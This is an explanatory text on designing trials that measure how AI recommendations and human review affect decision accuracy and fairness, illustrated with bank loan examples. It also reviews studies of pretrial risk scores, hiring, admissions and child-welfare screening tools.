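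Randomising officers keeps an officer's earlier cases from affecting the comparison, but the bank needs more officers, because a few exceptional ones in one group can distort the result. For the same reason, it can't treat 200 files from one officer as 200 independent tests. Officers also talk to each other, and if those with the model tell the others that it treats self-employed applicants harshly, the second group is no longer unaided. The bank can avoid this by randomising whole branches, but then it has even fewer units to compare.

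Of the 274 trials in the review, 189 randomised people, 52 individual decisions and 11 groups of people. Another 21 compared people's decisions before and after they received the AI's help. In every trial somebody used an AI more than once, but only 51 of the 274 (19 per cent) examined whether the AI's effect changed with use or lasted after the AI was removed. The count of 51 is approximate because an AI tool found and screened the papers and extracted the data, and one researcher then checked the results, correcting 36 entries on this question.

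### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that describe how an AI's influence develops. Each effect compares people at the same point in time. A(past, now) is people's average accuracy, where "past" and "now" are each 1 if they had the AI in that period and 0 if they didn't. For example, A(0, 1) is the average accuracy of people who have the AI now but never had it before.

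- Global effect = A(1, 1) − A(0, 0), the result of always having the AI instead of never having it
- Immediate effect = A(0, 1) − A(0, 0), the result of having it for the first time
- Habituation effect = A(1, 1) − A(0, 1), the difference that earlier use makes to people who have it now
- Skilling effect = A(1, 0) − A(0, 0), the difference that earlier use makes to people who have just lost it

Suppose a bank divides its officers into four groups and measures their accuracy in week 12:

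| Weeks 1 to 11 | Week 12 | Accuracy in week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 80% |
| Without AI | With AI | 88% |
| With AI | With AI | 84% |
| With AI | Without AI | 76% |

In percentage points, the global effect is 84 − 80 = +4, the immediate effect is 88 − 80 = +8, the habituation effect is 84 − 88 = −4, and the skilling effect is 76 − 80 = −4. The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, here 8 − 4 = 4, because A(0, 1) cancels out when the two are added.

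A bank that tested its officers only on their first day with the model would expect a gain of eight points but end up with four. If the model then went offline, its officers would make more mistakes than if they had never used it, a negative skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi call "deskilling". One week's figures aren't enough to tell whether the loss lasts, since officers may only need a few days to get used to working alone again.

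Whether each effect is positive or negative helps the bank decide what to do next. If the model helps at first but less later, as it does here, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular extra training, or showing recommendations only on the cases where they are most likely to help. If it does harm at first and helps later, officers should practise on past files before using it on real applicants. But the bank can't tell from the four effects why behaviour changed. A fall in the catch rate would suggest that officers have started to over-rely on the model, while a rise in the false override rate would suggest that they have started to ignore good advice. Interviews with the officers can help explain either change.

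The trial must measure all four groups in the same week because other things besides habit change over time. Suppose the model's global effect was six points in week 1 and four in week 12, while its immediate effect rose from six to eight, perhaps because applications became harder to judge unaided. Habit has then reduced the model's effect by four points. The global effect fell by only two because the rise in the immediate effect offset part of that reduction: (8 − 6) + (−4) = −2.

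### The stepped double wedge

The four groups in the example form the smallest version of a design that Wang and Baiocchi call the stepped double wedge. Larger versions stagger the dates on which people gain or lose access to the AI, so researchers can see how quickly habits form. With four periods there are eight schedules. The last column shows how Wang and Baiocchi's formula divides 80 officers among them to minimize the worst-case total squared error of the four estimates.

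| Schedule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | – | 14 |
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI | 12 |
| Start in period 2 | – | AI | AI | AI | 10 |
| Start in period 3 | – | – | AI | AI | 10 |
| Start in period 4 | – | – | – | AI | 12 |
| Stop in period 2 | AI | – | – | – | 7 |
| Stop in period 3 | AI | AI | – | – | 7 |
| Stop in period 4 | AI | AI | AI | – | 8 |

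In period 3, 20 officers have had the model from the start (the 12 who always have it and the 8 who will lose it in period 4), and 26 have never had it. Comparing these two groups gives the global effect. The 10 officers who start in period 3 provide A(0, 1), and the 7 who stop in period 3 provide A(1, 0).

Seven officers may be too few to show a skilling effect in one period. Suppose each officer reviews 200 files per period, and the officers' underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of five points. The 95 per cent margin around a skilling effect of −4 points would then be about five points either way, so the bank could not rule out zero effect. Averaging results over several periods would narrow the margin.

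The design is also an inefficient way to measure the global effect alone, since only 46 of the 80 officers contribute to it in period 3. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the design needed more than about 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising cases did when habits were strong, and more than about 3,700 when they were weak. A bank with 80 officers should therefore use the design if it needs to know about habituation and skill. If it only wants to know whether the model helps overall, comparing two groups, one with the model and one without, will work better.

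The design assumes that each person makes one decision per period and that the AI stays the same throughout. If the bank uses week-long periods, "first use" will include several days in which officers are already forming habits. An assistant that adapts to its user would need a different design, because the person and the AI would both be changing.

### Writing down what counts as success

A trial like this produces several true numbers, and people can choose the one that suits them. The supplier could advertise the eight-point gain at first use, while an officer who dislikes the model could point to the four-point loss after its withdrawal. The bank should therefore fix its criteria before anyone sees the results. They might read as follows:

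- The main measure is the share of wrong decisions in the last period, with wrong refusals and wrong grants counting equally.
- Officers with the model make at least two fewer errors per 100 files than officers without it, and no more errors than the model alone.
- Officers catch at least 60 per cent of the model's wrong recommendations.
- Accuracy after withdrawal is no more than three points below that of officers who never had the model.
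- If the results are too uncertain to settle any of these points, the bank extends the trial and does not adopt the model in the meantime.

In the example, the officers outperform their unaided colleagues by the required margin but fail the withdrawal test. Without a written limit, the bank might easily have decided that a four-point loss was acceptable. The last criterion matters because an estimate that does not differ significantly from zero is compatible with a useful gain, a harmful loss or no effect.

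### Pretrial risk scores in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, researchers randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then combines the scores with other information into a recommendation.

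*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which court staff calculated scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not manipulate the case numbers because only the clerk who assigned them knew which number came next.

The early data cover 1,891 people, each at their first arrest in the study. The judge released 705 of 943 on a signature without seeing the scores, and 705 of 948 after seeing them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed nearly the same data and found that the judge's decisions matched 75.5 per cent of the recommendations when the scores were shown. Most of this agreement was not deference, because the decisions also matched 69.9 per cent of the recommendations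 that the judge never saw. Showing the scores raised agreement by only about six points and did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions.

#### Outcomes that nobody sees

To count wrong decisions, the researchers had to solve the problem of missing outcomes. The court learns whether someone would come back and stay out of trouble without bail only if the judge releases them on a signature. Banks similarly don't learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid a loan.

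Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomisation can reveal the change in the number of errors even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose a bank randomises 2,000 live applications, half with the model's advice and half without:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Granted and repaid | 630 | 660 |
| Granted and defaulted | 70 | 60 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 300 | 280 |

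With the model, wrong grants fall from 70 to 60. The number of wrong refusals is unknown in both groups, but applicants were assigned at random, so each group should contain about the same number of people who would repay. If that number is 800, officers wrongly refused 170 without the model (800 − 630) and 140 with it (800 − 660). If it is 750, they wrongly refused 120 and 90. Either way, the model prevented 30 wrong refusals and 10 wrong grants, a total of 40 errors per 1,000 applications, or four percentage points.

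In general, with both kinds of error counting equally:

change in errors = change in (granted and defaulted) − change in (granted and repaid)

In this example, the formula gives −10 − 30 = −40. The bank can multiply the second term by a weight to make wrong refusals count for more or less. The formula gives only the change in errors, not the total, so the bank still needs files with known answers to calculate a catch rate.

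The method also assumes that the recommendation affects repayment only through the officer's decision. The calculation would be wrong if an officer told an applicant about a low score and the applicant then tried harder to repay. It would also be wrong if officers used the score to set the size of the loan, since a smaller loan is easier to repay.

#### Judging the AI alone

No case in Dane County was decided by the algorithm alone, but its stored recommendations still allow a limited comparison with human decisions. Suppose that in 1,000 unaided decisions, a bank's officers granted 100 loans that the model would have refused, and 80 were repaid. The officers made 20 errors on those loans, and the model would have made 80. The officers also refused 60 people whom the model would have accepted, and the bank can't know how many of them would have repaid. If all 60 would have repaid, the model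 ties with the officers overall. If all 60 would have defaulted, it makes 120 more errors than the officers. In either case, the model alone would have been no better than the officers.

Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated similar limits and narrowed them by using both halves of the trial. The algorithm alone would have required bail unnecessarily much more often than the judge did, and on violent crime it would have been wrong more often overall. They later applied a large language model to the same cases, and it also did worse than the judge. A bank could reuse its trial data in the same way to compare rival products that its officers have never seen.

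#### How far to trust the result

Both analyses use early data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present theirs as an illustration of the method, ahead of the trial's final results. The trial randomised cases, so the same judge had the scores in some cases and not in others. If the judge learned from the printouts which facts mattered and applied this to cases without scores, the trial would understate the scores' influence. Imai and colleagues looked for signs that one case affected another and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the test may have been too weak to detect any such effect.

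The definition of a right decision is also open to dispute. Ben-Michael and colleagues count bail as correct whenever the person would have misbehaved after release on a signature, but bail doesn't always prevent misbehaviour. Imai and colleagues estimate that 67 per cent of people would appear in court whatever the judge decided and 20 per cent would miss a date even with high bail, so bail makes a difference for only 13 per cent. Those estimates assume that the researchers had data on everything relevant that the judge considered, but the judge sometimes heard about a person's job, family and ties to the area, which the data did not include.

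### Two scores for the same college applicant

A trial can also test whether the particular score a reviewer sees changes the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19,545 real applications to a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle.

The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the same kinds of information. They trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores, on a scale of one to ten, to 73.2 per cent of applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which score to show the admissions officers, who did not know which model had produced it.

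Inventing low scores for some applicants would have been unethical. Here neither model was clearly better, and no score automatically admitted or excluded anyone. Lee and colleagues still acknowledge that the design had a real consequence for applicants who happened to get the lower of their two scores.

Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could be zero. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. Applicants with high scores were still admitted far more often than those with low ones, evidently because the officers favored many of the same strengths that raised the models' scores. Someone looking only at the correlation between scores and admissions could have concluded that the scores influenced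 the officers.

The experiment can't rule out that a higher score raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, and only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score.

It also doesn't show how the officers used the scores. They may have ignored them, or taken them seriously but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and experienced staff weighed it against essays and recommendation letters. A loan officer who has ninety seconds to decide and sees the word "refuse" on the screen might react very differently.

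A bank can use this design without knowing which loan decisions are correct. If it has two versions of its model with similar accuracy, it can randomise which one its officers see. If the choice of version often changes who gets a loan, some applicants are losing out because of arbitrary differences in how the developer trained the model. If it makes no difference, the bank still has to find out whether its officers are exercising judgement or ignoring the model.

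### What a trial cannot show and when a smaller test will do

A twelve-week trial can't show how officers will behave after two years. Wang and Baiocchi leave long-term effects out of their framework because estimating them generally requires strong assumptions or extremely large datasets. The results also apply only to the version of the model, the kinds of applicants and the working conditions in the trial. If the developer retrains the model or the bank halves the time officers have for each file, the trial's results may no longer apply.

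Rare errors may not appear in a trial. If the model makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 files, a trial with 8,000 files has a 45 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Developers and banks therefore have to construct files that might provoke such mistakes. A trial large enough to measure average accuracy may also be far too small to compare groups of applicants.

Many questions don't need a full trial. If the software discards overrides, one test file is enough to discover it. If an update leaves the screen unchanged, the bank can first run the new version on stored files and see which recommendations change. If hardly any change, and experts find no new kinds of error among those that do, the bank has little reason to repeat the trial.

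A small test can also show that review is clearly inadequate. Suppose the bank requires a catch rate of 60 per cent and gives each of 20 officers a normal queue of files containing one wrong recommendation. If only two officers catch the error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 1 to 32 per cent, and the bank can stop there and improve the review. If 14 catch it, the interval runs from about 46 to 88 per cent, and the bank needs the larger trial to find out whether its officers meet the standard.

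## How AI advice and human review affect different groups

Human review can reduce a bank's total number of wrong lending decisions and still put one group of applicants at a disadvantage. Suppose the loan model is equally likely to refuse men and women who would repay, but loan officers correct most of its wrong refusals of men and few of its wrong refusals of women. Overall accuracy rises, but women who would repay become more likely to be refused a loan than men who would.

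### Four routes to an unequal outcome

The AI may make more errors about one group, for example because its training data included few women with their own businesses. Reviewers may also catch fewer of the errors about a group, perhaps because the documents that would reveal them are in a language the officers read poorly. Reviewers may show selective adherence, following a recommendation more readily when it fits what they already believe about the group. An officer who thinks women run riskier businesses might confirm "refuse" for a woman at once, but check a man's bank statements first. Finally, reviewers may have their own preferences, which would affect their decisions even without an AI.

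Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, and all of them would repay. The model wrongly refuses 40 of the men. The officers override 20 of those refusals, but they also refuse 10 men whom the model would have accepted, so 30 men are wrongly refused in the end. The table shows how the number of women wrongly refused could be the same or higher.

| | Women the model wrongly refuses | Refusals officers correct | Women officers refuse despite "grant" | Women who lose out |
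|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference between the groups | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Model makes more errors about women | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Officers miss more of the errors about women | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Selective adherence, or a preference for men | 40 | 15 | 15 | 40 |

Forty women lose out in each of the unequal cases, so the final count doesn't show the cause, and each cause needs a different remedy. Retraining the model helps if its errors are unequal, but it won't help officers who can't read the documents.

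Selective adherence and a plain preference for men are in the same row because they can produce the same record. To tell them apart, the bank has to know how the same officers decide without the model. If the officers are just as hard on women without the model, its advice is not the cause.

When the model wrongly refuses 60 women and 40 men, review halves the gap from 20 people to 10, even though officers correct the same share of wrong refusals, half, in both groups. A narrower gap after review therefore doesn't prove that reviewers noticed any bias.

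### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The experiment that the EDPS cites on unfair recommendations examined several of these routes together. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it for the Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

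The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, to simulate doing a job, they had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To simulate repaying a bank, they gave the same people a loan worth €4.30, tripled it, and let them decide how much of the total to send back.

The researchers then trained two AI models for hiring and two for lending to predict which applicants would do well. For each task, the "fair" model used an applicant's age, education, income and score on a questionnaire that served as an interview, and the "generic" model also used gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

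That summer, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Those with an AI saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate by gender and nationality, and that relying on the fair one would not. Everyone's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

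The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, despite the warning. Without an AI, they favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. The fair AI removed that tendency, while the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Before choosing, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured, and Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. These preferences predicted their choices about equally well whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues had considered whether prejudiced people would treat an unbiased score as a baseline and adjust it more precisely to suit their own preferences. The results did not support this, but they also did not show that a fair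 AI makes reviewers' own judgement fairer.

#### Why weak advice still changed who was chosen

Although the advice reversed the direction of discrimination, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, because they followed the advice so little. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more money by always following the AI, but those who had an AI earned no more than those who didn't.

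Advice that changes few decisions can still affect a group's chances if it always favours one side. Suppose people choosing between a man and a woman choose the woman in 52 of every 100 pairs. If an AI that favours men changes five of those choices, women are chosen in only 47 pairs, and their small advantage becomes a small disadvantage.

"Algorithm aversion" may overstate the finding, however. Nobody in the experiment received the same advice from a person, so the experiment can't show that the professionals discounted the advice because it came from an algorithm. They might have preferred their own judgement to anyone else's.

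Gaudeul and colleagues also report that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched theirs. This would happen even if they ignored the advice, because people who share the AI's preferences would often make the same choice anyway. Preferences mattered equally with and without an AI, so the simplest reading is that advice and preferences influenced choices separately. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reviewers add their own preferences to decisions than that they follow advice selectively.

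#### What the task left out

The professionals saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic AI, so they could not draw on information it lacked, such as a hospital letter. Doing quick sums and sending back part of a €13 windfall are also poor substitutes for doing a job and repaying a loan over years. The professionals had no employer watching and no rules on whom to accept. The size of the effects may therefore be quite different in a bank.

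Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest some changes an employer might make. They saw themselves as representing their company and put its interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the Joint Research Centre, recommends such guidance and suggests showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

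### Whether advice counts for more when it fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, studied selective adherence in experiments where participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. In the first two experiments, members of the public did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it.

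Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern in a third experiment, with civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to bias. This is plausible but untested, because the study had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal.

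A later experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), compared AI advice that fitted stereotypes with advice that contradicted them. Its 528 participants screened résumés for 16 occupations. For each vacancy, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Names and club memberships indicated whether a candidate was white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. All the candidates were men, and the researchers had matched their work histories for quality.

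Some of the simulated AI recommendations favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs and non-white candidates for badly paid ones, while others did the reverse. People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice was biased, they favoured the recommended group up to 90 per cent of the time, and they followed the advice closely whether or not it fitted the racial stereotype.

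The résumé experiment's result is far from the Joint Research Centre's 55 per cent, but the two tasks were very different. The résumé candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up little by picking the recommended one. The professionals in Italy and Germany chose between people who differed in income, education and interview score, and the professionals' pay depended on their choices. Real shortlists contain both closely matched and clearly different candidates. A biased AI can probably do the most damage when candidates are closely matched, because the reviewer has no strong reason to disagree with it.

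Wilson and colleagues also had some people take an implicit association test before the task. The test measures unconscious associations, here between race and social status, by timing how fast a person sorts words or pictures. Taking the test first led people to select candidates who went against the stereotype 13 per cent more often. People's measured associations did not explain how they responded to the AI, so the test may have worked mainly as a reminder. The researchers did not follow participants over the following weeks to see whether the effect lasted.

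### Allegheny County's child-welfare workers

Earlier research suggests that reviewers can reduce the disparities that an AI would produce alone. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, they began using a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A 2022 paper reported that the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points if the county had relied on the tool alone, but differed by 9 points when workers used the tool.

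The county then told the researchers that it used different data and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected percentages of children in cases where the workers had a choice.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
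|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |

The main finding still holds, since the workers' gap is 10.8 points smaller than the tool's. But the workers' gap is almost the same as the gap before the county had a tool. Review apparently stopped the tool from making the county's decisions more unequal but did little to make them more equal than before, although other things may also have changed between the two periods.

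The tool never made these decisions alone. The simulation counts every child with a high-risk rating as investigated, and a different cut-off would have changed the gap. An investigation rate also doesn't show which families needed an investigation. The researchers compared accuracy too. The tool first appeared 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but with the new data it appeared 2 points less accurate, so the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also doubt that the comparison is fair to workers, who may be trying to achieve something other than the outcome the tool predicts.

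*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined the same tool and found no sign that workers followed it differently for Black and white children in a way that would have compounded earlier injustice. Lee and colleagues note in their summary of the study that workers were also less likely to follow a score when it was miscalculated, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

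### A randomised trial in child protection

The Allegheny studies could not randomise who saw the tool. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a more recent trial that randomised access to a similar tool at another American child-protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal to foster care. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions and were free to disregard it.

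Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families as before. The hospital records matter because they come from outside the agency, whereas using only investigations or foster placements would have meant judging the workers by their own agency's decisions.

The results for different groups are promising but much less certain. In the group without the tool, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than others. With the tool, these gaps were about half as large, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample, or roughly 190 cases.

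Without the tool, teams investigated Black children far more often than other children, even after Grimon and Mills accounted for underlying risk. With the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often than without it, and at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills detected no accompanying rise in harm, but there were so few children that they could have missed a moderate one.

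In this case the score seems to have corrected workers' decisions. It is harder to establish whether workers also corrected the algorithm, because the law and practical limits ruled out letting it decide alone. Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if it had. They conclude that workers with the tool probably did better than the algorithm alone would have, and spared Hispanic and low-income families some of the extra investigations that following the score would have caused.

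The teams had information that the score did not use, above all what the caller had just reported. The score summarised the family's history, which workers otherwise had to look up piece by piece. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams talked more about family structure and recent changes in the child's circumstances when they had the tool. According to Almog, the workers had also received training on what information they had that the algorithm lacked, and their managers encouraged them to consult the algorithm.

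### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023 an AI has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can check or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. They measured gender balance with a parity ratio:

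parity ratio = share of available women selected ÷ share of available men selected

A ratio of 1 means that women and men in the database were equally likely to be selected, and a ratio below 1 means that women were less likely.

| Candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, if recruiters had simply contacted them | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
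| People contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| – from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – from the recruiters' own search afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who checked the AI's ranked list made choices that were more balanced than the ranking, and their own searches afterwards were more balanced still. Kaya and Bogers think seeing the recommendations made those later searches more balanced. They also note that balance improved as recruiters gave candidates more attention. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.69 for the people whose entries they saw and 0.81 for those they contacted.

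The combined process did better than either the AI or the recruiters alone, but the study did not assign vacancies at random. Recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill. If they checked it more often for jobs with plenty of female candidates, that alone would raise the ratio. The main ratios also compare everyone in the database, not just people qualified for a given job, so a run of vacancies for electricians would lower them even if recruiters acted fairly. Kaya works at Jobindex, which gave the researchers unusually full data but also a stake in the result.

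Jobindex had hidden names, photographs and gender from its recruiters. They could still guess gender from other details, but they had less opportunity to favour men or women directly than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who saw each applicant's gender on screen. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI's imbalance may come from earlier decisions it learned from, made when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

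### When judges depart from risk scores

Human discretion can widen disparities between groups. Lee and colleagues describe Alex Albright's study of a Kentucky bail reform that introduced a recommended default based on risk scores. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, and these overrides widened racial disparities in detention. In the terms used for the bank example, the judges may have shown selective adherence, trusting lenient advice less when the defendant was Black, or they may have acted on a preference they would have followed anyway.

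Judges in Virginia departed from sentencing advice in more mixed ways, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac. Age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, while race predicted longer sentences for Black people. Lee and colleagues add that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Freedom to depart from the score lets a judge treat a 19-year-old gently, which may be justified, but it also leaves room for prejudice. The records don't contain everything the judges knew, so they can't establish how much of the racial difference is due to prejudice.

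Other court studies found little effect either way. The early Dane County results showed no significant change in error rates for any race or gender. A 2024 review of 21 articles on risk scores found little evidence of racially unequal effects, but few of the studies were high quality. Most of these findings predate 2025, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still called for better evidence on how judges respond to advice in their 2026 review.

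A recent admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues had a similar result. One of its two models gave somewhat higher scores to students from underrepresented minorities and to students who were the first in their family to attend university. Showing reviewers a higher score did not measurably change the chances of applicants in these groups. Reviewers who give a score little weight protect applicants from its quirks, but they would also lose most of the benefit of a fairer score.

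### Differences between reviewers

The same advice can also affect reviewers differently, so an applicant's chances may depend on who reviews the application. The evidence that experience protects against poor use of AI advice is weak. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good. He calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, neither hiring experience nor experience with AI changed how people responded to biased advice. People's opinion of the advice did make a difference, but even those who considered it poor or unimportant sometimes followed its bias.

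How reviewers use their extra information may matter more than how long they have been in the job. The bail court study that Almog cites covered 62 judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the few who did better than the algorithm when they overrode it were significantly less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. A bank officer who distrusts foreign addresses could make the same mistake, which would mainly harm migrants.

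Monitoring can also affect some reviewers more than others. In Almog's image experiment, the prospect of discussing their AI use with a researcher made people use it less, but white participants showed no such effect. Non-white participants' AI use fell by 9.6 percentage points more than white participants' did, and their accuracy fell by 4 points more. Of all groups, Asian participants used the AI most when no discussion was planned and least when one was. Almog found no significant differences by gender or age.

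This analysis was exploratory, with only about 40 non-white participants in each half of the experiment, and the statistical evidence was weaker for the difference in accuracy than for the difference in AI use. Still, the result is another reason for a bank not to rank officers by their overrides. If officers from minorities expect colleagues to judge them more harshly for relying on the model, they may reject good advice when the bank monitors them, which would make their figures worse.

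### What set the more successful settings apart

Whether human review narrows or widens a gap between groups depends largely on how unequal the reviewers' decisions are without the AI. Allegheny's workers had a smaller racial gap than the tool would have had, and they kept it about the same size. In Kentucky, the judges were harsher on Black defendants than the defaults were, so their overrides widened the gap. The professionals in Italy and Germany moved part of the way towards the recommendations of whichever AI they had. A bank that knows only how its model treats each group therefore can't predict whether its officers will narrow or widen a gap. It also needs to know how the officers' own decisions have treated each group.

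Information that the AI lacks seems to help reviewers, as it did in child protection. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, reviewers had only the AI's own inputs and their personal preferences, so any departure from a fair recommendation was likely to reflect those preferences. But judges in Kentucky and Virginia also had information that the scores left out, and disparities still appeared. Extra information gives a reviewer a legitimate reason to depart from the advice, but it can also serve as an excuse. The child-protection workers had to discuss their extra information with colleagues and record it in shared notes.

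Hiding an applicant's gender or ethnicity, as Jobindex did, makes it harder for reviewers to act on a preference. It doesn't correct the AI's errors, and it could prevent an officer from noticing that the model keeps refusing women with the same kind of business. The analyst who studies the bank's decisions in bulk would still need to know applicants' gender and ethnicity.

These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in country, profession and type of AI, so any of them could be wrong. The child-protection trial offers a little evidence about team size within a single setting. The tool reduced disparities more when larger teams used it, possibly because colleagues question each other's assumptions. However, the agency did not assign workers to teams at random, and the larger teams may have differed in other ways.

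## Testing review for differences between groups

The bank's test of 1,000 loan applications gave one catch rate and one error rate for all applicants, which can hide large differences between groups. To look for them, the bank takes these steps:

1. Before anyone sees the results, choose the groups, the fairness measure and the largest gap the bank would accept.
2. For each group, calculate the model's error rate, the officers' catch rate and false override rate, and the error rate of the final decisions.
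3. Work out how far the model and the officers each contribute to any gap.
4. Check whether the test was large enough to support the conclusion.
5. Choose a remedy that fits the cause.

### Choosing the groups and the measure

The list should include the groups that discrimination law protects and any for which the developer has reported weak results. The bank writes the list before making any comparisons because anyone who compares enough groups will find a gap by chance. If there are no real differences, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent significance level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

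Common fairness measures can conflict. Suppose 80 of every 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 50 of every 100 in another. In both groups, the bank refuses 10 per cent of those who would repay and 80 per cent of those who would not.

| Per 100 applicants | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 8 | 5 |
| Rightly refused | 16 | 40 |
| All refusals | 24 | 45 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 67% | 89% |

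People who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, a standard called equality of opportunity. But the bank refuses the second group almost twice as often, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. A larger share of its refusals are also wrong in the first group. As long as the groups repay at different rates and the bank wrongly refuses anyone, it cannot make all three measures equal across the groups.

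The choice of measure depends on the harm. If the main harm is that creditworthy people go without a loan, the bank should compare refusal rates among people in each group who would repay. If other lenders can see a refusal and hold it against the applicant, the reliability of refusals in each group matters more. Equal approval rates make most sense where the bank distrusts its own evidence of who would repay.

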